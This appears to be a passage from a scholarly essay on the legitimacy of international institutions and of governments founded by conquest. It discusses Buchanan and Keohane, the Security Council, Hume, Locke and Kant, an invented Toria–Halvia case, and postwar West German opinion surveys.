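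Judged by Pettit's standard, the weakest point is that the Council controls whether the Ombudsperson's office continues to exist. Her mandate runs for a few years at a time, and the Council renewed it most recently in 2024. The Council has followed every recommendation, but it could abolish the office by letting the mandate lapse, so it resembles the master who has always been kind. The comparison is not quite fair, because if the Council abolished the office, European courts would go on reviewing the freezes and more governments might stop applying them. Petitioners owe a good part of their security to judges whom the Council does not appoint, which gives some support to Macdonald's view that power needs organised opponents outside it.

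### The World Bank Inspection Panel

Villagers who lose their land to a dam can make a similar complaint against the World Bank, which lends to governments for development. In the 1980s the Bank backed the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, which was to displace well over 100,000 people. Villagers and campaigners protested for years, and in 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement. The Bank's board created the three-member Inspection Panel in 1993. Any two or more people in a borrowing country can ask the panel to investigate a project that they believe has harmed or will harm them because the Bank ignored its own policies.

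The panel asks the Bank's management for a response and then advises the board on whether to investigate. If the board approves an investigation, the panel reports its findings, management proposes remedies, and the board decides what to do. The first request, in 1994, concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project the next year. In 2015 the Bank cancelled its funding for a road in Uganda after complaints that construction workers had sexually abused girls living nearby. But the panel cannot stop a project or award compensation, and it has no rule like the one that puts the Ombudsperson's recommendation into effect unless every member objects.

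People harmed by such lending have had less help from outside courts than Kadi had. The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, helped finance a coal plant in Gujarat, and local fishermen and farmers sued the corporation in the United States over the plant. In 2019 the US Supreme Court held that international organisations do not have absolute immunity from lawsuits. Lower courts still dismissed the case, because the conduct at issue had not taken place mainly in the United States.

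Both the panel and the Ombudsperson hear complaints after others have made the rules. Villagers can show that the Bank broke its resettlement policy, but they cannot ask the panel to find that the policy is too weak. A listed person can show that he no longer has ties to Al-Qaida, but the Ombudsperson cannot change the criteria for listing. To get them changed he needs a government with influence in the Council, and Kadi, as a Saudi, could not vote a government in or out.

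## The view that several criteria must be weighed together

Kadi could complain that the sanctions committee had denied him a hearing, and that the Saudi government, which was supposed to represent him, did not answer to its own citizens. If state consent were all that mattered, neither complaint would count against the committee, because Saudi Arabia had joined the UN freely. Buchanan and Keohane think no single test is adequate for international bodies. They propose a "Complex Standard" that combines the consent of democracies, three criteria for an institution's conduct, and a requirement that outsiders be able to examine and challenge the institution.

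They have two reasons for building it this way. First, people disagree about what justice requires, so a usable standard has to rest on the few moral points that most of them share. Second, nobody yet knows how to divide responsibility for global justice among states, trade bodies, banks and courts, so an institution's proper goals may change, and the standard has to allow for that.

### Consent, rights, benefits and integrity

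Besides normally needing the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, an institution must meet three criteria.

The first criterion is minimal moral acceptability, which means that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating human rights. Buchanan and Keohane include only the least controversial rights, namely physical security, subsistence, and freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations, though they expect to ask for more as people reach a clearer view of human rights. They also warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty because it has the money and nobody else is acting. If the World Bank could afford to bring clean water to a region that everyone else ignores but lent for roads instead, it would commit an injustice only if someone could show that the duty to provide water falls on the Bank.

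Comparative benefit means that an institution provides goods that people could not otherwise get. An institution's legitimacy is in doubt if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and could replace it without excessive disruption or expense and without violating basic rights. A small shortfall does not undermine legitimacy, because stability is also valuable. But an institution that keeps refusing an obvious improvement gives people reason to think its officials are incompetent or not serious. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN Commission on Human Rights, whose members included notorious human rights abusers and which Libya chaired in 2003. The UN replaced it in 2006.

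Institutional integrity means that an institution follows its own procedures and pursues its stated goals. In the 1990s the International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons, according to research by Randall Stone that Buchanan and Keohane cite. The Fund might still have done more good than any alternative at the time, but its borrowers could not rely on it to keep doing so. Buchanan and Keohane therefore treat comparative benefit as a measure of how well an institution performs now and integrity as evidence of how well it will perform later.

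### What outsiders can find out

Few people can judge for themselves whether the Fund's loans help more than they harm. Officials know much more about their institution than outsiders do, and they have reasons to hide its failures. Buchanan and Keohane therefore add requirements about information.

In Buchanan and Keohane's analysis, accountability requires standards for those in power, information about their performance, and someone able to penalise them. Most international bodies already have all of this. The World Bank has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors, but closer supervision by those donors would do little for a villager living beside a Bank-funded dam. So an institution must also let people argue about whom it should answer to, and for what. This requires what they call broad transparency. The institution has to give usable information to outsiders as well as its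 official supervisors, and publicly justify its more controversial policies in time for critics to respond. They suggest adapting the procedure in which national agencies publish draft rules for comment before adopting them.

Outsiders can also use broad transparency as evidence about things they cannot measure. They will find it hard to tell whether a lending programme works, for example, but they can easily see whether the lender refuses to release its repayment figures. Buchanan and Keohane compare the outsider to someone buying a used car, who can reasonably assume that something is wrong if the seller will not let a mechanic look at it. Likewise, an institution that persistently withholds the information people need to assess it is presumptively illegitimate.

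Outsiders such as journalists, campaigners and researchers each hold fragments of information, and officials cannot predict when someone will put them together. This gives officials a reason to behave well even when nobody seems to be watching. Buchanan and Keohane admit that openness can do harm, for example when diplomats grandstand in public negotiations and the talks collapse. They still favour openness by default, because further public debate can correct the effects of too much openness, while the public cannot respond to decisions it never hears about.

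An institution's legitimacy therefore depends partly on its surroundings. With the same rules and staff, it would have a weaker claim to rule in a world without a free press.

### Degrees, and an exception

Buchanan and Keohane treat the three criteria as what Rawls calls "counting principles" rather than as strict conditions. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully it meets them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Strict conditions would sometimes have perverse results. Suppose a relief agency feeds a million refugees, and auditors find that its managers ignore its own rules on contracts. If integrity were a necessary condition, the agency would lose its right to run the camps, and a warlord who blocked its lorries would not be wronging it.

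They allow an institution to fail one or two of the criteria and still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. There must be no feasible alternative, life without the institution must be bad enough, and there must be reason to believe that the institution has the resources and political will to correct the fault. The relief agency qualifies if nobody else can feed the refugees and its directors are replacing the managers. Without the requirement of political will, an institution could rely on the exception forever and would have a motive to stop alternatives from emerging. The size of the benefit matters too. A body that protects basic rights may be legitimate despite lacking integrity, but a trade body that abuses human rights cannot make up for this by gradually lowering tariffs.

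### The Security Council

Buchanan and Keohane take several of their examples of failure from the Security Council, though they do not reach an overall verdict on it.

Nearly every democracy belongs to the UN and none has left for good, which counts in the Council's favor on democratic consent. Their membership shows that they accept having a Council, but it is weaker evidence that they accept its current form, because members cannot easily renegotiate the terms. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council. The Council's size has changed only once, in 1965, when it grew from eleven seats to fifteen. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil have campaigned for permanent seats for decades.

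The most serious charges against the Council on basic rights concern sanctions. The embargo it imposed on Iraq in 1990 caused severe hardship, although later surveys did not support the Iraqi government's claim that it had killed hundreds of thousands of children. The Council responded with the Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and it later turned to sanctions on named individuals. These avoided starving a population, but they led the Council to blacklist people on undisclosed evidence, a practice that Kadi challenged and that the Ombudsperson partly remedies. The Council has therefore done serious wrongs, but it has usually made some attempt to correct them.

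The Council's failures to act are a different matter. In April 1994, with the genocide in Rwanda under way, the Council voted to cut its peacekeeping force there from about 2,500 to 270. The warning about duty dumping implies that being able to help does not by itself create a duty. But the Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace, and the Council has accepted the prevention of mass killing as one of its own goals. Buchanan and Keohane treat this under integrity, and argue that it counts against the Council's legitimacy if the way it makes decisions leaves it unable to stop large-scale violations of basic rights. The Council's record since they wrote has been poor. Russia cast more than a dozen vetoes over Syria's civil war, and in February 2022 it vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine. The United States has vetoed several calls for a ceasefire in Gaza.

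The Oil-for-Food Programme was a failure of integrity. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of the companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. According to Buchanan and Keohane, the most damaging charge was that neither the Security Council's oversight bodies nor the Secretary-General's office followed the UN's own accountability procedures.

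The Council has a stronger case on benefits. Only it can order sanctions that bind every state, and political scientists have found that fewer civilians die in civil wars when the UN deploys more troops. But a better Council is easy to describe. In 2015 France and Mexico led a call for the permanent members to hold back their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. More than 100 governments supported it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Scherz points out that feasibility is relative to an agent and a time. Here, the other 188 UN members cannot remove the veto, but the five permanent members could agree to restrain it tomorrow. If we treat their refusal as fixed, the Council looks like the best institution available, and its most powerful members can protect its legitimacy by blocking reform. Their refusal should therefore count against the Council's legitimacy.

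The Council's record on transparency is mixed. Governments vote and explain their votes in public, but do much of the bargaining in private consultations that leave no public record. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, so a government that casts one must expect questions. An independent inquiry led by the American banker Paul Volcker exposed the Oil-for-Food frauds in detail. Critics can therefore learn a good deal about the Council, but the amendment rule gives them almost no way to change whom it answers to.

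The exception does not apply to the Security Council, because at least three of its permanent members have shown little will to correct its main fault, even though there may be no alternative to it and a world without it might well be grim. Its claim to authority therefore depends on how far it meets the ordinary criteria, which varies with what it is doing. It has a good claim when it sends peacekeepers to monitor a ceasefire that both sides want, and a much weaker one when it freezes a person's assets.

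### Weights, disagreement and force

Counting the principles each institution meets can rank two institutions only if one is at least as good as the other on every criterion. Otherwise the ranking can depend on the criteria's weights, which Buchanan and Keohane don't give. Suppose one institution scores 9 out of 10 for benefit and 4 for integrity, and another scores 6 and 8. If benefit counts double, the first leads 22 to 20, but if integrity counts double, the second leads 22 to 17.

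Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, objects that weighing several criteria together leaves no clear way to tell whether an institution is legitimate, and that comparative benefit and integrity are really marks of good management. Choe also finds the standard weak on enforcement. Laws against predatory lending protect a poor client who borrows from a local American bank, but a poor country that borrows from the World Bank has no similar protection. Choe's alternative puts due process and equal treatment first, including impartial review of decisions.

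The lack of a sharp line matters less than Choe suggests. Legitimacy gives reasons to comply that other reasons can outweigh, so a stronger claim to legitimacy can give a weightier reason. Buchanan and Keohane also assign enforcement to national legislatures, which can act on what campaigners discover. In 1993, for example, members of the US Congress used their control over American contributions to press the World Bank to set up its Inspection Panel. But poor countries' legislatures have no such leverage, and Choe's complaint holds for them.

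The political theorist Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, finds gaps in the criteria themselves. If legitimacy requires the consent of democracies, it is unclear whether India should count for more than Iceland, or what follows when democracies disagree. The comparative benefit criterion also doesn't specify whose benefit counts. A body set up to stop irregular migration might serve governments in both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants.

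In his view, Buchanan and Keohane repeatedly mistake political conflict for a lack of knowledge. More information about the migration body would not settle the dispute, because governments and migrants want different things. The standard does not specify who must decide. Holding the powerful to account also requires someone able to punish them, so well-informed discussion is not enough. He would treat the criteria as a list of values that often conflict, and ask first to whom an authority must justify itself.

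This is the best argument that the standard settles for too little democracy. Buchanan and Keohane reply that the conditions for global democracy do not exist, and that their standard still serves democratic values by promoting public reasoning and equal concern for everyone's interests. Campaigning organisations can publicise harms to people whose governments ignore them. But those people did not choose these organisations and cannot dismiss them, so they still depend on others to take up their cause.

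Buchanan and Keohane wrote for institutions that do not try to monopolise force and that need states' consent for their major actions. Their safeguards rely on these limits. Campaigners can investigate the World Bank because it has no police to arrest them, and legislatures can withhold money because it has no power to tax. A body with both powers might publish its accounts and respect basic rights for years, then stop, and nobody outside it could make it resume. Such a body would have to meet further conditions before it had a right to rule. Many international bodies, by contrast, neither coerce anyone nor create moral obligations. *Legitimacy as the right to function* (Hilbrich 2021) proposes a broader concept of legitimacy to cover them.

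### Standards that rise with power

Scherz argues that the more power an institution has, the more it should have to do to be legitimate. An institution's rules can narrow people's choices and take decisions away from their democracies, so she measures its power by how much it threatens people's control over their lives. She considers how many subjects an institution makes rules on, how sensitive those subjects are, whether the rules apply directly or only after states adopt them, and how far their effects reach. She then distinguishes three levels.

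| Power | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Does not violate them | Continuing consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Takes care that its rules do not undermine them | People affected can contest its rules and actions | People affected have a right to be consulted |
| High | Protects people from violations by others | Representation through democratic states | Individuals and states have rights to take part |

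Each level adds requirements to those of the levels below it, and every institution must provide comparative benefits and broad transparency. The International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates matters such as radio frequencies, belongs at the lowest level, and the EU at the highest. Even if states formally adopt an institution's rules for themselves, the institution still counts as having direct power if they cannot realistically refuse.

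The Complex Standard is thus roughly adequate for a modest technical body but too lenient for a powerful one. Scherz suggests that UN peace enforcement and the UN's procedures for removing names from sanctions lists may belong at the highest level. The Security Council could not meet the standard at that level, since two of its permanent members are not democracies and individuals have no part in its decisions. She leaves open what to require of powerful institutions, such as the Council, that include both democratic and undemocratic states.

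An institution that people badly need may count as illegitimate under a standard that rises with power, because the most powerful bodies often deal with the worst dangers. Graded standards would therefore still need an exception like Buchanan and Keohane's. Scherz also does not settle how to weigh the four aspects of power against one another, so the problem of weights returns when someone assigns an institution to a level.

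### Standards that depend on function

Erman (2018) argues in *A Function-Sensitive Approach to the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that the right principle of legitimacy depends on what an institution does, such as making laws, making or carrying out policy, or monitoring others. On her view, everyone subject to a body's laws should have an equal say in its basic form and main goals. People whom its policies significantly affect need their fundamental interests protected, and those who carry out decisions must be impartial.

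Separate principles explain the Council's uneven record. Monitoring a ceasefire mainly requires impartiality, which UN observers can often provide. But in 2001 the Council ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, so fifteen governments in effect passed a law for the whole world. Giving every state an equal say would have required something much closer to a treaty that all of them could negotiate.

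Erman also denies that anyone can judge a function on its own. An efficient civil service does not make a dictatorship legitimate, and an agency that carries out rules perfectly still needs a mandate from a body with the authority to give one. Few international institutions could pass this test. Fifty-one states founded the UN in 1945, when most of Africa and much of Asia were under colonial rule, and the main victors of the war had already secured their vetoes on the Security Council. If a mandate must come from people who had an equal say, then the mandates of even the Council's best peacekeeping missions are defective.

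## Whether an authority founded by force can become legitimate

If the right to rule had to come from people who had an equal say at the founding, nearly every state would lack it, as would the UN. William the Conqueror took England in 1066, and the United States occupies land that settlers and soldiers took from Native Americans. Anyone who thinks the British and American governments have some right to rule today must therefore believe in acquired legitimacy, a right to rule that an authority lacked at its founding and gained later. Defenders of a new ruler who seized power over the whole world could make the same claim for him.

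### Hume on how governments begin

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. He was attacking the doctrine, made famous by John Locke, that rulers get their authority from the people's agreement. Supporters of that doctrine admired the Revolution of 1688, when England replaced one king with another, but Hume answered that a majority of seven hundred people had decided this for nearly ten million.

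Hume also denied that people consent to a government by staying in the country. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages cannot really leave. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep. The man does not accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Hume thought people must obey governments for the same reason that they must keep promises. Trade depends on people keeping their word and society depends on their obeying magistrates, so he saw no point in deriving the duty to obey from a promise. This explains why people should obey some government, but Hume admitted that it is often hard to say which one. He gave great weight to possession of power. People obey a conqueror out of fear at first, but in time they come to regard his family as their lawful rulers. After many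 generations, Hume thought, it no longer matters if historians discover that the first of the line was a usurper. He argued similarly that every field has at some time changed hands through fraud or force, so nobody could own land if a valid title required every past transfer to have been just.

Hume is right that reopening every old title would do more harm than it repaired. But his own examples show that time does less to make a ruler legitimate than his theory suggests. He noted that the House of Lancaster ruled England for about sixty years while the supporters of its rivals seemed to multiply daily. The Stuarts had been out of power for about as long when he wrote, yet he blamed their supporters because the country had been right to expel the family, not because of the years that had passed. He also wrote that people who hate a usurper have not consented to him merely because his garrisons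 have kept them quiet for ten or twelve years.

### Power first and law afterwards

Kant also thought that subjects should leave their government's origins alone, but he gave a different reason. People who live side by side without a common law cannot treat one another rightly, even if they mean well, because each is judge in his own case. *The Postulate of Public Right* explains that, for Kant, rightful relations are possible only under a legal order with a definite constitution. Someone must have the power to enforce that order, and Kant accepted in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that it can be expected to begin only by force. He later added that when a revolution succeeds, people must obey the new government even though the revolution was wrong. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), he allowed the subjects of even a tyrannical ruler only "freedom of the pen", so they could publish their objections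 but not resist.

This rule requires people to obey a usurper from his first day in office, and would require them to obey anyone who overthrew him. It therefore favours stability and does not show that a particular ruler deserves his place. Kant still thought that rulers have a duty to reform, and to make only laws that a whole people could have agreed to. He did not extend the argument to conquest abroad. In his view, the people of a defeated country keep their civil freedom, and the victor may not turn their country into a colony.

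The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, argues that global power must come before global justice. He holds that people owe one another economic justice, as distinct from humanitarian help, only if they live under a common sovereign that coerces them and makes laws in their name. No such sovereign exists above states, so on his view the gap between Swiss and Bolivian incomes is not an injustice, although it would still be wrong to let Bolivians starve. Nagel uses the history of states to suggest how a global power might arise. Kings built up central power by force and for their own ends, and their subjects could then try to control it. Ella (2023), in *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, quotes him as calling unjust regimes "necessary precursors of the progress toward legitimacy and democracy". Nagel thinks the first global institutions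 will have to be tolerable to the most powerful states.

Nagel's claim is about the order of events, and he calls the first regime illegitimate, so a conqueror cannot cite him as giving it a right to rule. But someone might help build an unjust global power in the hope that others would reform it later. There is only modest historical support for that hope. English kings called parliaments because they needed taxes for their wars, and later governments widened the vote partly because they needed workers and soldiers. When subjects won control over their rulers, the rulers usually depended on them. But many empires ended when the rulers left, without ever sharing power with the people they ruled.

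### How an authority uses its power now

Pettit also sets the founding aside, because he thinks legitimacy depends on how a government exercises power over people now. Citizens never gave the state its power the way the gambler gave his sister the bank card. Pettit thinks they have no complaint about this, because they were born into a system of states that history has made almost impossible to undo, and there is nobody of whom they could demand that all states disappear. On this view, a government that began in conquest becomes legitimate once its citizens share control of it equally.

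Pettit's reason is convincing for the system of states as a whole, but much less so for a conquest that happened last year, because that conqueror can withdraw. Pettit also accepts that a state's founders can still subject people to their will after the founding. He imagines a state run by a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens would wish. Even if the robot could do this well, he argues, later generations would be subject to the will of the people who installed it, unless they could question the arrangement and decide whether to keep it.

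*Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom* begins with Edmund, the Earl of Gloucester's illegitimate son in *King Lear*, whom Applbaum calls a great theorist of political legitimacy. Edmund asks why his birth should make people think less of him than of his brother, when he is just as able. One could fairly ask the same about a well-run government with a shameful past. But Edmund asks while scheming to take his brother's inheritance with a forged letter, and a usurper who says that origins no longer matter also stands to gain from the answer.

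### Locke and Simmons on old wrongs

Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that conquest is as far from setting up a government "as demolishing an house is from building a new one". A robber who breaks in and forces the owner at knifepoint to sign over his estate gains no title to it, and Locke thought the same was true of a conqueror with an army. Even a conqueror with a just cause gains power only over those who took part in the unjust war against him, and none over their children. Locke thought that the Greeks could justly throw off Turkish rule whenever they got the chance, although the Turks had taken Constantinople more than two centuries earlier. Only consent could give such a ruler authority, and the people had to be free when they gave it.

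Hume replied that hardly any government has ever met this condition. Simmons accepts this and argues that existing states therefore have no right to rule most of the people they govern. He does not conclude that people should overthrow these states, since many laws are worth obeying for other reasons.

Simmons also argues, in a 1995 article on Native American land, *Historical Rights and Fair Shares*, that the victims of old wrongs keep their claims. Suppose a tribe of a thousand people held a large valley before settlers seized it, and millions of people now need land nearby. Simmons grants that the needs of others may have shrunk the tribe's fair share, but he denies that it has shrunk to nothing or that the tribe must take it somewhere else. On this view, a conqueror may over time come to owe his victims less land than he took, but he still owes them some.

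### The end of the right of conquest

Until the twentieth century, international law let a state that won a war gain valid title to territory whether or not its cause was just, as Sharon Korman's history *The Right of Conquest* (1996) describes. Usually the loser signed the land over in a peace treaty, as Mexico did in 1848 when it ceded California to the United States. A state that had completely defeated its enemy could annex the territory without a treaty, as Prussia annexed Hanover in 1866. The practical defence of this rule was much like Hume's. No court had authority over states to decide whose cause was just, so if titles had depended on that question, nobody could have been sure where the borders were.

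Governments abandoned the right of conquest in stages. In 1919 the members of the League of Nations promised to respect one another's territory, and the Pact of Paris followed in 1928. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise the result, and the League's members adopted the same policy. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that no state should recognise territory gained by the threat or use of force as lawfully acquired. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a victor can no longer gain title by forcing the loser to sign a treaty.

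Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue in *The Internationalists* (2017) that the Pact of Paris was the turning point. They count about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, and about one every four years after 1948. An average state's annual chance of suffering a conquest fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent. They also argue that the victors of the Second World War mostly reversed the conquests made since 1928 and left older ones alone. Others give more credit to nuclear weapons or American power. The political scientist Dan Altman has found that states still seize territory by force, but in smaller pieces that are less likely to start a war.

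The ban on conquest is not retroactive, so earlier conquests can still support a valid title. This is reasonable for a legal system that needs settled borders, but people whom an empire conquered in 1890 suffered the same wrong as those conquered in 1935. The 1928 Island of Palmas decision suggests a better way to treat old titles. The United States claimed the island, which lies near the Philippines, through Spain, whose sailors had probably discovered it. The arbitrator, Max Huber, awarded it to the Netherlands, which had governed it peacefully for a long time. He held that a state must have acquired its right under the law of the time and must continue to meet the conditions that later law sets for keeping it. Applied to the right to rule, his second requirement means that an old conquest does not excuse a government from today's standards.

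Governments have accepted some conquests despite the ban on taking territory by force. India took Goa from Portugal in 1961, and Portugal recognised Indian rule there in the 1970s. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and Australia recognised its rule a few years later. In 1999 Indonesia let the East Timorese vote on autonomy within Indonesia, and 78.5 per cent rejected it, which led to independence. Their obedience over the previous twenty-four years had not meant that they accepted Indonesian rule.

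### Four ways to gain a right to rule

Four kinds of change might give a conqueror a right to rule, but they are easy to confuse because they tend to happen together over fifty years. An invented case can separate them. Toria, a country of thirty million people, invades Halvia, a democracy of two million. It deports the government, gives thousands of farms to Torian settlers and appoints a governor, who censors the press and controls what schools teach. In year 20 a drought begins, and the rivers both countries use fall by half. By year 40, deaths among children under five have fallen from 80 per thousand to 20. Toria then ends the censorship and in year 45 holds a referendum on whether Halvia should remain part of Toria. By year 50 few people remember the invasion.

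The passage of time is the weakest of the four. If it were enough, a governor who jailed every critic for fifty years would gain the same right to rule as one who let them speak. Over the years, the people who ordered the invasion die, Halvians and settlers marry, and families make plans that rely on Torian law. Each of these changes may give someone a claim, but that claim rests on what happened, not on how much time passed.

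The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in a 1992 article, *Superseding Historic Injustice*, that changed circumstances can make an unjust arrangement just. He imagines several groups on a savanna, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into another's waterhole, which is unjust because the intruders have enough water of their own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except that one, and the intruders now have a right to share it. Waldron had in mind land claims such as those of the Māori in New Zealand, and he thought a wrong could be superseded in this way even if nobody had ever put it right.

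The drought could therefore entitle Torians to some of Halvia's water. Settlers' grandchildren who have never lived anywhere else may also have a right to stay, though not necessarily to keep all the land. But sharing a river requires a joint water authority, and neither the drought nor the settlers' needs justify having a Torian governor run Halvia's courts and schools. Waldron's argument can justify changes in who is entitled to land and water, but it gives much less support to a claim to govern. A conqueror might also cause the change he relies on, like the ruler who abolished every other fire brigade and then took credit for his own. Toria would be in that position if the rivers fell because it dammed them upstream.

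Good performance also supports a narrower claim than it seems to. Suppose child deaths in similar countries that stayed independent fell from 80 per thousand to 25 over the same forty years. Toria's rule would then account for at most 5 of the 60 deaths per thousand that it appears to have prevented. Even if Toria caused the whole fall, on Raz's account this would support only the authority of its health officials. They would have had that authority from the first year they did better than Halvians would do by themselves, so the fifty years would add only a longer record for people to check.

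Later consent is the most promising of the four because it can address the original wrong directly. The Halvians never had a chance to refuse, and a fair referendum would give them one. But whether the referendum is fair depends largely on who votes. Suppose 60 per cent vote to remain part of Toria, and that settlers and their descendants make up 30 per cent of the voters and 95 per cent of them vote to stay. They supply 28.5 of the 60 percentage points, so only 45 per cent of the other voters wanted to stay. The majority exists only because the invasion changed who lived in Halvia. Excluding settlers' descendants who were born there would also be unfair. One solution is to require a majority in both groups, though this would let either group block the other.

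A fair vote for Toria would give it a right to govern from then on, but would not make the previous forty-five years rightful. Similarly, a state that freely keeps some terms of a forced treaty is in effect making a new treaty. Halvians would also need to be able to change their minds later, because someone can agree to an arrangement and still be at another's mercy within it. Pettit gives the example of a foreigner who became a slave in order to live in Rome.

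### Acceptance that the ruler produced

In year 39, before the censorship ended, a poll might have found that 80 per cent of Halvians thought the governor had a right to rule. The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for such cases in essays collected as *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). He argued that a state must be able to offer each person it coerces a justification for its power, and that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if that same power produced their acceptance.

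The 80 per cent would fail this test, because Halvian children had learned at school that Torian troops came to end a famine, and anyone who printed the truth went to prison. The poll shows sociological legitimacy, but it is not evidence that the governor had a right to rule. Williams's test is also a problem for Hume's account of how conquered people come to accept their rulers, because the habit forms under a prince who watches for any sign of revolt. It is less of a problem for Hume's main argument, which rests on people's need for order and not on their beliefs.

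Every government runs schools, however, and French children learn to approve of the French Republic. If such teaching were enough to discount people's acceptance, no state could rely on that acceptance. Williams elsewhere suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A French woman who learns that her school taught her to value elections can still think of good reasons to value them, but a Halvian who learns that there was no famine loses his reason for thinking the invasion was a rescue. Other cases are harder to judge. A mother may be grateful to the governor for a clinic that saved her child, and her gratitude is well founded even though he controls the news.

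Under this test, the referendum in year 45 is also weaker evidence of legitimacy, because nearly all the voters went to school under the censors and had only five years of open debate before they voted. Toria could meet this objection by opening its archives and holding another vote ten or fifteen years later. Public acceptance would be even harder to trust if a ruler could use AI to persuade people one by one.

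### What the five standards would require of Toria

On the state consent view, Toria would first have to restore a Halvian government that was free to refuse, and then reach a new agreement with it. Fifty years of obedience would not help, because a forced treaty stays void under Article 52. Locke's condition is similar, but it concerns the consent of the people rather than of their government. An agreement with a government that Toria could dismiss would meet neither condition.

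A democrat would want Halvians to have an equal vote, but seats in Toria's parliament would not be enough. Two million Halvians in a country of thirty-two million would have about 6 per cent of the votes and could lose on every issue that mattered to them. Toria drew the borders by force, and voting inside them cannot show that they are right, so Halvians would also need their own vote on whether to be part of Toria.

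Raz's account is the easiest for Toria to satisfy because it does not depend on how Toria's rule began, but it also grants Toria the least authority, covering only matters such as health care. Pettit would accept a government founded by force if Halvians shared control of it equally. Their control would have to be secure, so an elected council that the governor could dissolve would not meet his standard.

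Buchanan and Keohane's criteria mostly concern what an institution does now, so Toria could gradually come to meet them. Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* also leaves open the possibility that rulers can be legitimate without being fully democratic. But the invasion would still count against Toria in some ways. If Toria left Halvian families without their farms or any compensation, it would be continuing an injustice, and keeping its archives closed would breach the requirement of broad transparency. As a state with police and an army, it would also have to meet conditions beyond those Buchanan and Keohane set for international bodies.

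Buchanan's account of when governments should recognise new states includes a condition against usurpation. They should not recognise a state created by unjustly destroying or displacing a legitimate one. The condition is meant to discourage invaders, who would otherwise have more reason to expect eventual recognition. But if nothing could ever make Toria's rule legitimate, Torians who wanted to end the censorship would lose one of their best arguments. A vote on independence that Toria could lose deals with both problems, because an invader could not count on winning it but a reforming government might.

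## What happened to governments imposed from outside

Toria is invented, but outside powers have imposed governments on many real countries, and in some of them pollsters have asked people what they thought of the result. The answers are evidence of sociological legitimacy. Whether acceptance gives a government the right to rule is a separate question. People who expect imposed rule to win acceptance usually cite West Germany and Japan after 1945.

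### West Germany

In 1945 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Germany into four zones and took over its government. Russell Dalton's *Changing Political Cultures* describes how the three Western powers removed Nazis from public office, gave newspaper licences only to people with strong democratic views, and set up youth groups to counteract the Hitler Youth. In 1948 the Western powers told the leaders of the German states in their zones to arrange for a constitution. Politicians chosen by the state parliaments drafted it, and the Western military governors approved it. This constitution, the Basic Law, took effect in May 1949 without a referendum. Voters elected a parliament that August, but the Western powers kept control of foreign and military policy for several more years and did not formally end the occupation until 1955.

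The American military government polled Germans in its zone throughout the early years of the occupation. In 1947 an average of 52 per cent said that National Socialism was a good idea badly carried out, five points more than the year before, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*. Large majorities preferred a government that guaranteed jobs to one that promoted personal liberty. Confidence in American efforts to rebuild the country fell from 70 per cent in 1945 to 44 per cent in 1947, then rose to 55 per cent in January 1948, possibly because the United States had announced the Marshall Plan, its programme of economic aid.

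West Germans were slow to accept their new constitution, the Basic Law. In 1955 only 30 per cent had a positive view of it and 51 per cent said they knew nothing about it, according to the political scientist David Conradt (1981) in *Cultura política, legitimidad, participación*. Positive views rose to 52 per cent in 1972 and 71 per cent in 1978. The 1978 figure is not strictly comparable, because pollsters had earlier asked whether the Basic Law was good, and in 1978 they asked whether Germany needed a new constitution. But the 1978 question began by reminding people that the Western powers had controlled and supervised the writing of the Basic Law, and most still wanted to keep it. Bernard Williams's worry about acceptance produced by a ruler has less force when people know how they got their constitution and endorse it anyway.

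Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed five countries in 1959 and 1960 for their book *The Civic Culture*. Only 7 per cent of Germans named their political institutions as something they were proud of, compared with 46 per cent of the British and 85 per cent of Americans. Almond and Verba concluded that Germans valued the state for what it delivered and had little attachment to it that would last through a serious crisis. Conradt thinks this had changed by the late 1960s. By the mid-1960s, between 70 and 90 per cent of adults supported basic features of democracy, such as parliament and party competition, including people who had gained little from the economic boom and people who opposed the governing Christian Democrats. *Der Deutschen Stolz* (1989) reports a survey from that year in which Germans were proudest of the Basic Law, followed by the economy, though they put their parliament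 last of seven choices.

Reunification in 1990 was the biggest test of this attachment. According to *Critically democratic* (Campbell, 2019), trust in institutions and satisfaction with democracy fell sharply and took many years to recover, but pride in the Basic Law held firm in the west, where it stood at 68 per cent in 2016. The paper finds that this pride depends partly on people's social background, values and trust in one another, which change more slowly than the economy.

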